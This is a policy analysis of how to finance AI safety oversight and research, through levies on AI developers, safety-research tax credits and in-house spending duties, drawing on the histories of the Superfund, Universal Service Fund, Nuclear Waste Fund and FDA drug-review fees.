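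The fourth part has the usual conflict between correcting behaviour and raising money. If the penalties work, they raise nothing for the research programme, which would then need a separate and steadier source of income.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's 2026 article has three mechanisms instead of four. It keeps the two credits but now describes public research as funded by tax benefits recaptured from unsafe developers. This makes the plan more attractive to politicians who oppose new taxes on American AI companies. It also weakens the deterrent, because a developer that had claimed $50 million of credits could lose that amount, while one that had never done any safety research would have nothing to give back.

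*AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), by the technology policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a more specific version of the research credit. Companies would get a 25% credit if they spend more on safety and security research than in the previous year, publish the findings and maintain a public policy on managing risk. The credit would expire after ten years. The group planned to press Republicans to add it to that year's budget package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025).

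The condition on extra spending is meant to avoid paying for work that companies would do anyway, but it can provide little reward for a lasting increase. Suppose a developer permanently raises its annual safety budget from $200 million to $300 million. If the credit covers only the increase, the developer receives $25 million in the first year and nothing afterwards, because $300 million has become the new baseline. Over ten years it spends an extra $1 billion and gets back 2.5% of it. A developer that alternated between $200 million and $300 million would receive $25 million every second year. The memo could also mean that a company that exceeds its baseline gets the credit on its whole budget. In that case the first developer would receive $75 million for its $100 million increase, but one that raised its budget from $200 million by one dollar would receive about $50 million. Fixing the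 baseline for several years would avoid most of these problems.

A credit against ordinary profit tax also does little immediate good for a company that makes a loss. Lawmakers could instead let developers subtract the credit from a levy on revenue, which they owe whether or not they are profitable. The credit could then be no larger than the levy. With a 25% credit, a developer that owes $20 million would reach that limit after $80 million of extra safety spending, and any further spending would earn no credit.

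In theory, a levy can finance a credit large enough to solve the problem of shared research. In the two-firm example, suppose the government charges each firm a fixed 2.5 units and pays half the cost of whatever it contributes. Each firm then chooses to give 5 units, for the ideal total of 10, and the levy exactly covers the subsidy. This works only if the firms treat the levy as fixed. If the government adjusts the bill afterwards to cover the credits, each firm realises that its own claims will raise its levy, and the total reaches only 8. Unlike a taxpayer among millions, one of five developers can't ignore this effect, so the government should set the levy in advance.

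### Relabelling ordinary work as safety

Every scheme that rewards safety spending has to define it, and companies will have a reason to stretch the definition. The American research credit shows how much effort even a simpler definition takes. The credit generally covers 20% of qualifying research spending above a base amount, and that spending can include staff wages, supplies and some payments to outside contractors, according to Tax Notes Federal (2025). An activity has to pass four tests to qualify, including that it tries to remove a technical uncertainty. KPMG's *Research credit audits updates and considerations* also lists eight exclusions, including research after commercial production begins and research in the social sciences.

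The law doesn't specify what form records must take, so companies and the tax authority can argue about whether the evidence is good enough. Highly paid specialists are especially difficult. Bloomberg Government's *Can Soaring Tech Salaries Still Qualify for R&D Tax Credits?* warns that a company claiming a salary of several million dollars may have to prove how the employee divided their time among projects. Thomson Reuters reports that companies now also have to break down their claims by product or process.

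A safety credit would be harder to police than the ordinary research credit, because the tax office would have to judge the purpose of the work as well as whether it was research. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it both less likely to do something dangerous and easier to sell. The eight areas on the Americans for Responsible Innovation list include data privacy, protection against unauthorised access and better collaboration between people and AI, all of which a software company would work on for commercial reasons. The list also includes AI governance, some of which the ordinary credit would presumably exclude as social science, so lawmakers could not simply copy that credit's definition of research.

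Results are not a reliable guide either. Arbel notes that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capabilities, so a company can present ordinary progress as progress on safety. He still thinks relabelling is manageable, because companies already have strong incentives to spend on capabilities and it would be irrational for them to risk a scandal by building an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy.

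That answers only part of the objection, because a company can claim the credit for work it was going to do anyway. If a developer has $1 billion of engineering costs and reclassifies 10% of them as safety spending, a 25% credit gives it $25 million and the public gets no additional research. Crediting only increases in safety spending slows this down, but the developer could reclassify another 10% the next year. Research-credit rules show where disputes would arise, but not how much money companies would claim this way.

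Compulsory publication is probably the best protection against developers claiming product improvements as safety research, because they will hesitate to do so if they then have to explain the improvements to their competitors. Publication also makes the research useful to others, which is the reason for subsidising it. However, the proposed rule lets companies redact sensitive material, so an outsider would have to check that they don't redact everything valuable.

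### Could paying feel like permission?

A charge might also make companies less careful, if they come to see it as buying the right to take a risk. The best-known evidence is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., but some came late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began fining parents who came at least ten minutes late. The fine was 10 shekels per child, about $2.70 at the time, on top of a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. The centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

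The table shows the average number of late pickups per centre each week.

| Period | Centres with the fine | Centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, fine in force | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after its removal | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pickups doubled in the centres with the fine and stayed high after it ended. One common explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents might have feared a serious consequence, such as losing their place, because the contract did not specify a penalty for lateness. Under this explanation, parents learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, and they remembered this after the fine ended.

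The study covers ten centres in one part of one city, a minor offence and a very small fine. Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that every fine has this effect, and they expect that a very large one would have stopped parents from coming late. But when Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) put a similar situation to people in an online survey, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, those who faced a fine expected to be late less often, and to return to their earlier behaviour when it ended. The survey also did not find the change in moral attitudes that the guilt explanation predicts. Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge that people may not act as they predict in a survey. However, Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, found that drivers in Israel ran far fewer red lights when the fine went up. Those drivers already faced a fine, whereas the parents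 had faced none, so the two field studies may both be right.

None of these studies is about large companies. A levy on revenue is also quite unlike the day-care fine, because a developer owes it however carefully it behaves, so the payment isn't a charge for carelessness and doesn't excuse it. A company might still tell the public that it has "paid for safety", or a manager might use the levy as a reason to refuse the safety team more staff. Lawmakers can deal with the first problem by stating that payment is not evidence of compliance or a defence in a lawsuit.

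The warning applies more directly to penalties. New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation of its frontier AI law is a published price, and a developer with sales of $50 billion a year takes in that much in under 11 minutes. If Gneezy and Rustichini's second explanation is right, a low maximum could be worse than a vague threat, because the company learns from it how little it has to fear. A regulator that can also delay a release or suspend a licence poses a more serious threat.

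### A duty to spend in-house

Lawmakers could instead make developers spend the money on safety themselves, as Josh Becker's California bill would. If the requirement were 5% of the research budget, a developer with a budget of $10 billion would have to spend $500 million on safety, 25 times the $20 million it would owe under a 0.1% levy on sales of $20 billion.

Unlike a revenue levy, a spending duty also changes the cost of other research. For every $95 a developer spent on capabilities research, it would have to spend $5 on safety research. If it saw no value in the safety work, the duty would act like a charge of about 5.3% on capabilities research. The duty would not affect a company that already spent more than 5% of its research budget on safety.

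The duty has serious drawbacks. Each company would choose its own subjects and have little reason to study faults that might stop it from selling a model. Five companies could each pay for the same experiment, and if they kept the results private, their research would add nothing to shared knowledge. Companies would also gain more by relabelling ordinary engineering as safety work. Relabelling $100 million would save a developer $100 million of real safety spending, compared with $25 million from a 25% credit.

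OpenAI's voluntary pledge shows why a rule that sets a percentage must also specify what it is a percentage of. In 2023 the company promised 20% of the computing power it had secured "to date" to a new team working on the control of very capable AI. Arbel says the team ended up with 1% to 2%, and OpenAI disbanded it in less than a year. If a company had 100 units of computing power when it made such a promise and 1,000 units two years later, 20% of the first amount would be 2% of the second. A legal duty would need to use each year's total and say whether it covers computing, salaries or both.

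A levy combined with a duty to maintain safety spending works better than either does alone. The levy on the two firms in the earlier example failed because they cut their own contributions. If the law required each firm to keep giving 3.33, a levy of 1.67 each would bring the total to the ideal 10. That is a third of the levy that would otherwise be necessary. AI developers grow too fast for a real law to use a fixed sum, but it could require them to keep safety at the same share of their research spending as before the levy. Lawmakers would need to base that share on accounts from the years before they announced the plan, or a developer could cut its safety budget first to get a lower floor. Developers that had always neglected safety would still have the lowest floor, so the law would also need a minimum percentage for everyone.

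## Which kinds of levy last?

A levy that pays for inspectors is of little use if lawmakers let it lapse just as the inspectors learn the job. Two well-known theories about which policies survive disagree on whether large numbers of people will defend a policy that benefits them all.

### Broad support or organised opposition

The hopeful prediction comes from research on the welfare state. Korpi and Palme argued in *The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality* (1998) that benefits for everyone can help the poor more than benefits reserved for the poor. Suppose one country spends $10 billion on aid and gives 80% of it to poor households, while another spends $40 billion on pensions and child allowances and gives them 25%. The poor get $8 billion in the first country and $10 billion in the second. On this theory, the larger budget survives because the middle class receives much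 of it and votes to protect it.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to defend a shared interest, because each member gains little from the fight and can leave the work to others. A small group with a lot at stake organises easily. The political scientist James Q. Wilson later sorted policies by who pays and who gains. When a few firms pay and the whole public gains, he expected a law to pass mainly after a scandal or disaster draws public attention. The firms keep lobbying after the public loses interest.

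A $100 million levy on five frontier developers fits Wilson's description. Each would pay $20 million a year on average, so a developer that spent $5 million on a successful campaign for repeal would recover the cost in three months. The oversight it funds comes to about 30 cents per American, and few people would write to a senator to defend the levy, even if the protection is worth many times that.

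The theories conflict less when we consider how much each person has at stake. A pensioner may live on her pension, so she has a strong reason to defend it, as well as millions of allies. Olson's argument concerns people who each have little to lose. On this reading, a policy's broad reach protects it only if it gives many people something they would miss.

### How well the welfare evidence holds up

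Korpi and Palme mostly compared 11 rich democracies, using household data from around 1985. Countries with more universal benefits spent more on them and had less poverty and inequality. But Gugushvili and Laenen (2021), in *Two decades after Korpi and Palme's "paradox of redistribution"*, point out that two steps of the argument went untested for lack of data: whether universal benefits create an alliance between the middle and working classes, and whether that alliance enlarges the budget. These two steps matter most for political durability.

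Later studies weakened the main finding. Lane Kenworthy repeated the analysis and found that the strong link between universal benefits and redistribution in 1985 had disappeared by 2005. Denmark had begun to target more of its spending, and American spending had become more universal as pensions grew. Marx, Salanauskaite and Verbist (2013), in *The Paradox of Redistribution Revisited*, studied more countries and found only a very weak relationship, in which targeting tended to go with slightly more redistribution. But Jacques and Noël (2018) defended the original claim with better measures of universalism. Using data from 20 countries between 2000 and 2011, they found that more universal systems spent more.

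Higher spending does not protect a programme from cuts. According to Gugushvili and Laenen, Paul Pierson found that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut universal programmes more deeply than aid for the poor, partly because large budgets offered larger savings. A study of 18 countries between 1990 and 2002 instead found slightly deeper cuts to aid for the poor. In nearly half of the countries, though, aid for the poor held up better than at least one social insurance programme.

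Even the strongest version of this research is about who receives money. An AI levy would give the public much the same protection whether five firms paid it or 100,000, so the research gives no reason to prefer a universal levy. It gives some reason to expect that people would defend a cash dividend, such as the one Senator Sanders wants his fund to pay, but an evaluation laboratory has no similar group of recipients to defend it.

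Social insurance is protected not only by the number of people it covers but also by their feeling that they have earned their pensions by paying in. Franklin Roosevelt wanted American workers to pay contributions partly for this reason. Firms can also feel entitled to a service they pay for. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their new medicines in return for faster decisions. The law expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it each time with the industry's support. An AI developer that pays for published research, or for tests of its rivals' models, gets little for itself in return and so has less reason to defend the levy.

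### The Superfund taxes

Congress created the Superfund programme in 1980 to clean up contaminated sites, including sites where no responsible party could pay. Three kinds of tax financed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025). By the mid-1990s, oil refiners and importers paid 9.7 cents a barrel, and makers and importers of listed chemicals paid between $0.22 and $4.87 a ton. Corporations in every industry paid 0.12% of a measure of their income above $2 million, whether or not they handled anything hazardous.

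All three taxes expired at the end of 1995. The Senate Finance Committee's *Superfund Reform Act of 1994* (1994) had recommended extending them to 2000, but Congress did not pass the bill, so the payers never had to win a vote for repeal. The government had spent all the tax money by the end of the 2003 budget year. The clean-ups continued, and general taxpayers paid for most of the work.

Congress took more than a quarter of a century to restore the Superfund taxes. When the Obama administration asked it to reinstate them from January 2011, the chemical industry immediately objected. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *EPA asks Congress to reinstate chemical waste Superfund tax*, the head of the industry's trade association said its companies had already paid for clean-ups "several times over". The chemical tax returned in July 2022 at double the old rates, and the oil tax returned in January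 2023 at 16.4 cents a barrel. Consumer prices had nearly doubled since 1995, so in real terms the chemical tax was about the same as before and the oil tax was lower.

The new taxes have raised less than officials expected. For the 2024 budget year, the government first forecast $2.55 billion and later estimated $1.2 billion. For 2025 it forecast $2.17 billion, but the quarterly receipts in OpenOMB's *Hazardous Substance Superfund*, a federal budget document, add up to $1.61 billion.

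The payers are also still fighting the chemical tax, as Olson's theory predicts. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, is campaigning for repeal, and ten members of the House and eight senators put forward bills to repeal the tax in early 2025. Yet the tax on corporate income, which had by far the broadest reach of the three, did worst. Congress formally repealed it in 2014, 19 years after it had lapsed, and did not bring it back with the other two.

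### The Universal Service Fund

The Universal Service Fund spends roughly $8 billion a year subsidising telephone and internet service for rural areas, schools, libraries, rural clinics and poor families. All American telecommunications providers must file a return that determines whether they contribute. Contributors pay a percentage of their interstate and international revenue. The levy has no expiry date, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) resets the percentage every quarter to raise the sum the programmes need.

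The FCC starts with the revenue it expects the providers to earn. It subtracts the sum it needs, because providers add the levy to their customers' bills and it should not tax the levy itself. It then takes off 1% for unpaid contributions. For the third quarter of 2026, the FCC (2026) expected revenue of $7.22 billion and needed $2.00 billion:

($7.22 billion − $2.00 billion) × 0.99 = $5.17 billion

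Dividing $2.00 billion by $5.17 billion gives a rate of 38.8%.

The rate has risen because the base is shrinking. For the fourth quarter of 2025, the FCC (2025) expected revenue of $7.87 billion and put the programmes' needs at $2.15 billion. Over the next three quarters, those needs fell by 7% but revenue fell by 8%, so the rate still rose. Broadband Breakfast's *USF Contribution Factor Hits Record 38.8% in Third Quarter* (2026) reported that the FCC had cut its projection of the programmes' needs by $125 million. Without that cut, the formula would have given a rate of about 42% instead of 38.8%.

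USAC, the non-profit company that administers the fund, lists a rate of 32.6% for the start of 2023 in *Contribution Factors* and a proposed rate of 48.3% for the start of 2027 in *Upcoming Dates*. At the proposed rate, a provider that passes on the full levy would add $4.83 to a $10 charge for long-distance calls. Customers have moved to services outside the base. The fund, meanwhile, now supports broadband much more than voice calls, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Universal Service Fund Contribution Factor Projected at 37.6% in 2026* (2025).

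The levy has nevertheless survived a serious legal challenge. Its opponents argued that Congress had unconstitutionally delegated its power to the FCC by letting it decide how much to collect. On 27 June 2025 the Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*, it held that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance and that the FCC had made the decisions itself, using USAC only for advice. The ruling strengthens the legal case for a federal AI assessment that recovers a regulator's costs by formula, as long as the law clearly defines the money's purpose and the agency itself makes the decisions.

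The fund has probably not survived mainly because of the breadth of its payers. Providers can show the levy as a separate line on their customers' bills, which gives them less reason to fight it. Some providers also receive money for delivering the subsidised service, and they would lose a lot without the fund, as would schools and libraries. Olson's reasoning supports the levy here, because the organised groups are among those who benefit. Because of the formula, supporters also do not need a vote in Congress whenever the base shrinks.

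An AI assessment could lose part of its base in a similar way if developers relabelled their sales, but the effects would be mild at first. If the base for a $100 million budget fell from $110 billion to $27.5 billion, the rate would rise from 0.09% to 0.36%. With the same fall in its base, a 3% levy would have to rise to 12% to raise as much as before, which would give developers a strong reason to escape it.

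### The Nuclear Waste Fund

The Nuclear Waste Fund had a narrow group of payers and a precise purpose. Under a 1982 law, nuclear power companies paid a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour they generated, and the Energy Department promised in return to start taking away their spent fuel by 1998. A household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours of nuclear electricity in a year would have paid about $10 towards the fee. The fee raised about $750 million a year.

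By the end of the 2009 budget year, the companies had paid $17.1 billion and the fund had earned $13.8 billion in interest, according to Power Magazine. The government had spent only $7.3 billion, mostly on studies and early design work for a repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. That year the Obama administration moved to abandon the repository but kept collecting the fee, and power companies and state utility regulators sued.

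In November 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the Energy Department to propose cutting the nuclear waste fee to zero. According to Pillsbury, the law firm that argued the case for the industry, the court called the department's method of calculating the fee "absolutely useless" and thought it unfair to charge for a "hypothetical option". The department asked Congress for the change in January 2014, and the court later refused to rehear the case. Power Magazine reported that Congress had 90 days to intervene and did not. Collection stopped in May, and the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, approved of the decision in *NEI Welcomes Suspension of 750 Million Nuclear Waste Fee* (2014).

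The fund has kept growing since then because it earns interest. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy (2026) puts its balance at more than $52 billion. The spent fuel is still at the power stations, and the Department of Energy expects its broken contracts to cost the government $37.6–44.5 billion. The oversight programme's requested 2026 budget covers managing the fund's investments, administering the contracts, legal services and guarding the Yucca Mountain site (Department of Energy, 2025).

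This is the clearest case of firms behaving like pension contributors. They had paid for something specific under contract, and they sued when they didn't receive it. But because they felt entitled to the waste disposal rather than the fee, their sense of entitlement led to the end of the levy.

Earth Track's *Nuclear Waste Fund* argues that it would have been more reasonable for the power companies to seek to have the fees held in escrow than to have them ended. Escrow is a separate account that the government could not have spent from until it made progress on disposal. The choice between ending payments and holding them in escrow would matter even more for an AI levy, because the power companies wanted the government to collect their waste, whereas a developer might be happy if nobody inspected its models. If payments stopped whenever inspections did, developers would gain by lobbying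 against the inspectors. Under escrow, they would gain nothing at first, and a later administration could use the money to restart inspections.

### Breadth, expiry dates, indexing and results

The histories differ in so many ways that no simple count of payers can explain them.

| Levy | Payers | Expiry date | How the rate changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Superfund oil and chemical taxes | Two industries | End of 1995 | New law needed | Lapsed, returned after 26–27 years |
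| Superfund corporate income tax | Corporations in every industry | End of 1995 | New law needed | Lapsed, not restored |
| Universal Service Fund | Telecommunications providers | None | Quarterly formula | Still in force, at a record rate |
| Nuclear waste fee | Nuclear power companies | None | Reviewed, never changed | Stopped by a court in 2014 |

Superfund's broad and narrow taxes paid for the same programme and expired on the same day, but Congress later reinstated only the narrow ones. This is evidence against the idea that breadth makes a levy last, though it isn't conclusive, because Congress has other ways to tax corporate profits. Comparing the Superfund taxes with the Universal Service Fund seems to favour a broad levy, but that comparison is weaker because the fund also had no expiry date, a rate that adjusted itself and well-organised recipients.

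Narrow levies can also last a long time. Nuclear power companies paid their fee for about three decades. Tobacco companies have paid for their own regulation since 2009, even though few industries are better at lobbying.

An expiry date makes a clearer difference. Repealing a permanent federal levy takes majorities in both houses and the president's signature. When a levy is about to expire, its supporters need those same approvals to renew it, while its opponents only have to block or delay the bill. The drug-review fees show that a levy can survive repeated deadlines if the payers want it renewed. The payers of Virginia's data-centre tax have no reason to want renewal and can wait for the tax to expire in 2028.

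The main benefit of an expiry date is a fresh look at whether the levy still makes sense. A law can get this benefit without an expiry date by repeating, every few years, the kind of review that the Federation of American Scientists proposes for an enlarged CAISI. The levy would stay in force meanwhile, so the inspectors would still be funded if a review were delayed.

Indexing affects how much a levy's revenue can buy more than whether the levy lasts. The restored oil tax rises with inflation, but the chemical tax doesn't. If prices rise by 3% a year, the top chemical rate of $9.74 a ton will be worth about $7.40 in 2022 money when the tax expires at the end of 2031. A levy set as a percentage of AI revenue needs no indexing, but a fixed budget does, and tying it to general inflation may not be enough. If the salaries of AI specialists rise by 10% a year while the budget rises by 3%, an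 agency that spends its whole budget on salaries could afford about 28% fewer staff after five years.

Visible results make a levy easier to defend at every stage. The nuclear fee lost in court because the payers could show that the service it was meant to fund did not exist. Superfund's recent spending is easier to defend because in 2022 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used part of a $3.5 billion grant from Congress to clear a backlog of 49 sites waiting for construction money, according to the EPA (2025). An AI testing centre could publish how many models it tested and what flaws it found. CAISI cannot do this while the administration's ban on publishing its assessments lasts, so a levy that funded it now would pay for work that neither voters nor developers could judge.

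### What an earmark can and cannot protect

An earmark keeps a levy's revenue from being spent on unrelated things, and it helps win support for the levy because voters and payers can see what they will get. That promise is only partly reliable, because a law that earmarks the new revenue may still let Congress cut the programme's existing funding.

Superfund's tax receipts have partly replaced its normal funding, although the EPA says the taxes were originally intended to add to it. In December 2022 Congress gave the EPA access each year to all of the previous year's tax receipts without a separate vote, which is about as strong as an American earmark gets. But for 2024 Congress cut the programme's normal funding by $744.5 million. The EPA released $696.2 million of tax money that year, and used part of its receipts to bring the clean-up and enforcement programmes back to their 2023 levels.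 Waste Dive reported that the administration's 2026 budget plan proposed replacing all of the appropriated money for clean-ups with tax receipts.

The risk that Congress will offset a levy by cutting ordinary funding is smaller for a new testing centre, which has little funding to cut. CAISI gets $10 million a year, so if a levy brought it $100 million and Congress withdrew all its ordinary funding, it would still be $90 million better off. Research grants are more exposed because existing science agencies already spend far larger sums, which Congress could quietly reduce. One remedy is to let the government collect the levy only if ordinary funding stays above a floor. American drug-review fees have such a rule, which gives the companies that pay them a reason to defend the FDA's budget.

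Diversion can also be indirect. The Nuclear Waste Fund still owns its balance on paper, but has lent most of it to the US Treasury. The government has used that cash for general spending and will have to tax or borrow to repay it. A future Congress may find it as hard to release $52 billion for a repository as to raise the same sum from scratch.

Overfunding is the opposite failure, and it gives opponents their best argument. The nuclear fee was supposed to change with the cost of the programme, but it never did, according to the Heritage Foundation's *DOE Can’t Collect Fees for Not Managing Nuclear Waste*. By 2009 the government had spent less than half of the fees it had collected, not counting interest. A 3% levy on AI revenue, reserved for testing and safety research, would soon have the same problem. An assessment like New York's avoids it if the state returns any surplus.

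### Public opinion on AI levies

Taxing AI companies was popular with American voters in 2026, but the level of support depended a good deal on the question. Ramzanali cites two polls that show clear majorities. The one for Project 270 surveyed voters in the states that decide presidential elections, and the one for Working Families Power, a progressive group, surveyed working-class voters. Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation, asked about several possible uses of the money. The survey company Verasight instead gave 1,000 people a list of policies and asked them to tick every one they wanted policymakers to adopt (*Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, 2026).

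| Sponsor or pollster | What people considered | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Project 270, October | New taxes on AI and big tech companies | 64% |
| Working Families Power, June | Taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to support workers | 69% |
| Data for Progress | Tax on AI companies for job training | 74% |
| Data for Progress | The same tax for a universal basic income | 59% |
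| Verasight, June | Taxing AI companies and data centres to pay every American a dividend | 39.9% |

Verasight's figure is lower partly because ticking an item on a list takes more interest than agreeing with a proposal. The item was still the most popular on the list, ahead of free retraining at 37.3%. Only 8.7% ticked "Do nothing". The 15-point gap in the Data for Progress results suggests people care about where the money goes. Sponsors may also choose wording that favors their view, and a question about corporations that "replace workers" encourages people to agree.

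A poll described in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* used even more one-sided wording. Respondents had to choose between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI and giving technology companies incentives to innovate, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". Nearly 60% chose the workers, including half of Donald Trump's voters. The question didn't mention a tax, so the result shows sympathy for workers more than support for any levy.

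None of these questions is about a levy to fund inspectors or safety research. Voters might like the idea, but their support for helping displaced workers may not carry over to it. Opinion polls also measure support before a levy exists, whereas Wilson's theory predicts trouble several years later, when the payers are still thinking about the levy but voters no longer are.

### What the companies want

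AI developers differ in their views on levies. Amodei has accepted the principle of higher taxes on AI companies. Faivre and Cen note that OpenAI has revived its chief executive Sam Altman's idea for an American Equity Fund, which would share out the gains from owning AI capital. Amodei and Altman have mostly discussed taxes as a way to spread wealth, which is easier to support in general terms than a charge to fund next year's inspections.

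Firms' responses to actual bills may be more revealing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, finds that the most burdensome state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. New York's bill first required outside evaluations of frontier models, but the final law omitted this requirement after fierce opposition. California added a similar requirement to its bill and then removed it, while Illinois kept one.

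However, New York's final law makes large developers pay for its enforcement. This suggests that the companies worry more about what an inspector could require than about a shared charge of $10.4 million. That is consistent with Olson's theory, in which a company fights in proportion to what it could lose. A levy of 3% of revenue would take $1.5 billion a year from a developer with $50 billion in annual sales, and companies would probably oppose it much more strongly.

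Political donors on both sides of the wider debate over AI regulation are spending heavily. Leading the Future, a campaign fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million, enough to cover a year of the levy described above. It announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The dispute covers much more than a levy, but a levy's supporters would face an existing organisation. They might also find an ally among the firms that would pay, a possibility missing from Wilson's picture of a few firms against a scattered public.

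### Passing a levy by simple majority, and repealing it

In the US Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, a tactic that blocks a final vote. Faivre and Cen think taxes have an advantage because Congress can pass them through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. The Democrats' 56 seats in the next Senate would be enough for reconciliation, but not for an ordinary bill if all Republicans opposed it.

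Senate rules exclude from reconciliation any provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its purpose. A levy and direct funding for a testing centre could probably qualify, but a requirement that developers hand over their models for testing probably could not. Congress might therefore fund inspectors without giving them the power to inspect models. The president can also veto the bill, and the Democrats' majorities fall well short of the two-thirds of each house needed to override him.

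The Superfund taxes show how a levy's route into law can affect its terms. The chemical tax came back in an infrastructure law that members of both parties voted for, and it has an expiry date and no inflation adjustment. The oil tax was part of what the Congressional Research Service (2021) called "the reconciliation bill", which passed in 2022 with no Republican votes. The oil tax is permanent and rises with inflation. One plausible explanation is that broad agreement requires weaker terms, though two taxes provide little evidence.

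A simple majority can also repeal a levy, even one that passed with 60 votes, because removing a tax affects the budget too. A rule requiring developers to submit to testing is better protected, since its opponents would normally need 60 votes to remove it. Lawmakers who can pass an ordinary bill should therefore put the duty to accept inspection in a separate clause that does not depend on the levy. If a later Congress repealed the levy, the inspectors would lose that income but keep their legal powers, and general revenue could pay for their work, as it did for Superfund's clean-ups.

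## Who should control and spend the money?

A public body can become lenient towards the firms that fund it, even if those firms have no formal say in its decisions. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated American savings banks until 2011, got its income from fees paid by the banks it supervised. Washington Mutual alone supplied 12–15% of that income. A Senate investigation found that the office's examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years, but that the office did not force the bank to fix them. The bank failed in September 2008. Money was probably only one reason for the leniency, but the risk of losing about an eighth of its income gave the office a motive to avoid confronting the bank.

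### How payers gain influence

A single frontier developer could supply half of an AI office's income, so the form of the levy matters. An office funded by a 0.1% levy on revenue would lose $10 million if it delayed a model that would have earned $10 billion, while an office with a fixed budget would lose nothing.

A levy that has to be renewed gives firms a regular chance to bargain. Before each five-year renewal of the American drug-review fees, the FDA negotiates a list of commitments with the industry, and Congress then votes on the package. Congress can change the terms, but if the talks drag on, the fees may lapse and the FDA may have to dismiss reviewers. The FDA also consults patients' groups, but they have no fees to withhold.

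The commitments are mostly service targets. For example, the FDA aims to decide on 90% of standard new drug applications within ten months of accepting them for review. Such targets make an agency answerable for speed, which is easy to measure, but barely address the quality of its decisions.

Seats on a governing board give payers more direct control. American cattle producers owe $1 for each animal they sell, and a board of producers and importers spends much of the money on promotion and research. This is reasonable when the programme is meant to help the people who pay for it. If an AI testing centre had the same arrangement, developers would help choose the people who test their systems.

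Voluntary funders can stop paying. Until 2002, the American accounting profession paid for its own watchdog, the Public Oversight Board. In 2000, the board planned special reviews of whether audit firms were independent of their clients, and the profession's representatives refused to pay for them.

### What the drug fees bought

Drug fees made reviews faster. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that the median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The FDA used the money to hire more reviewers, so it could speed up reviews without making them less careful.

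The evidence on safety is disputed. Safety problems later led companies to withdraw 3.1% of the new drugs that the FDA approved in the eight years before the fees and 3.5% of those it approved in the eight years after, a difference of about one drug. But Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn or to need a severe warning later. FDA staff challenged their data, and the researchers corrected some errors but kept their main conclusion.

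Another 2008 study, by Tomas Philipson and colleagues, estimated that faster access to drugs had saved 140,000–310,000 years of life and caused the loss of at most 56,000. These findings are compatible because a deadline can cause some bad decisions even if the system does more good than harm overall.

An AI office has less reason than a drug regulator to accept deadlines for its testing. Patients can die waiting for a delayed medicine, whereas a developer whose chatbot is delayed by a month usually loses sales. Developers would still want the office to promise quick testing in return for their money. If lawmakers agree to that, they should also publish how often serious flaws appear in models after the office has finished testing them.

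The fees also had side effects on the FDA's other work. At first, the agency could spend them only on reviewing applications, not on monitoring drugs already on the market. It also had to keep its ordinary spending on reviews above a minimum, which put pressure on its other programmes. Legislators who copy that rule for AI testing should check where the testing agency would find the money.

### Four ways to control the budget

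| Who controls the money | Who sets the total | Who chooses the projects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Legislators, usually each year | An agency, within their limits | Lobbying or a late budget can cut it off |
| Regulator with a ring-fenced budget | A formula or an approved budget | The regulator | It may depend on the firms it inspects |
| Research council | Legislators or a fixed share of a levy | Panels of researchers | Slow decisions, and reviewers with ties to developers |
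| Industry-run fund | The companies, unless a law sets it | Their board or advisers | It can avoid research that would hurt sales |

Annual appropriation lets elected politicians stop an agency that wastes money, but it also lets developers seek a cut to the agency's budget every year. A ring-fenced budget lets a regulator offer experts longer contracts, and legislators could keep some control by approving that budget for several years at a time. A tax office could collect the levy so that inspectors never bargain with a developer over its bill.

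A research council is better suited than a regulator to award grants. A regulator that controlled all the research would have little reason to fund a study that might show its own rules don't work. Developers know a great deal about how their models fail, so the council should ask for their advice. But if developers also voted on grants, they could reject a project because it might delay a product.

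### Who hires AI auditors under the new state laws?

Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, each developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. This mostly means checking that the developer has published what it must and follows its own safety plan, which an auditor could do without testing any models.

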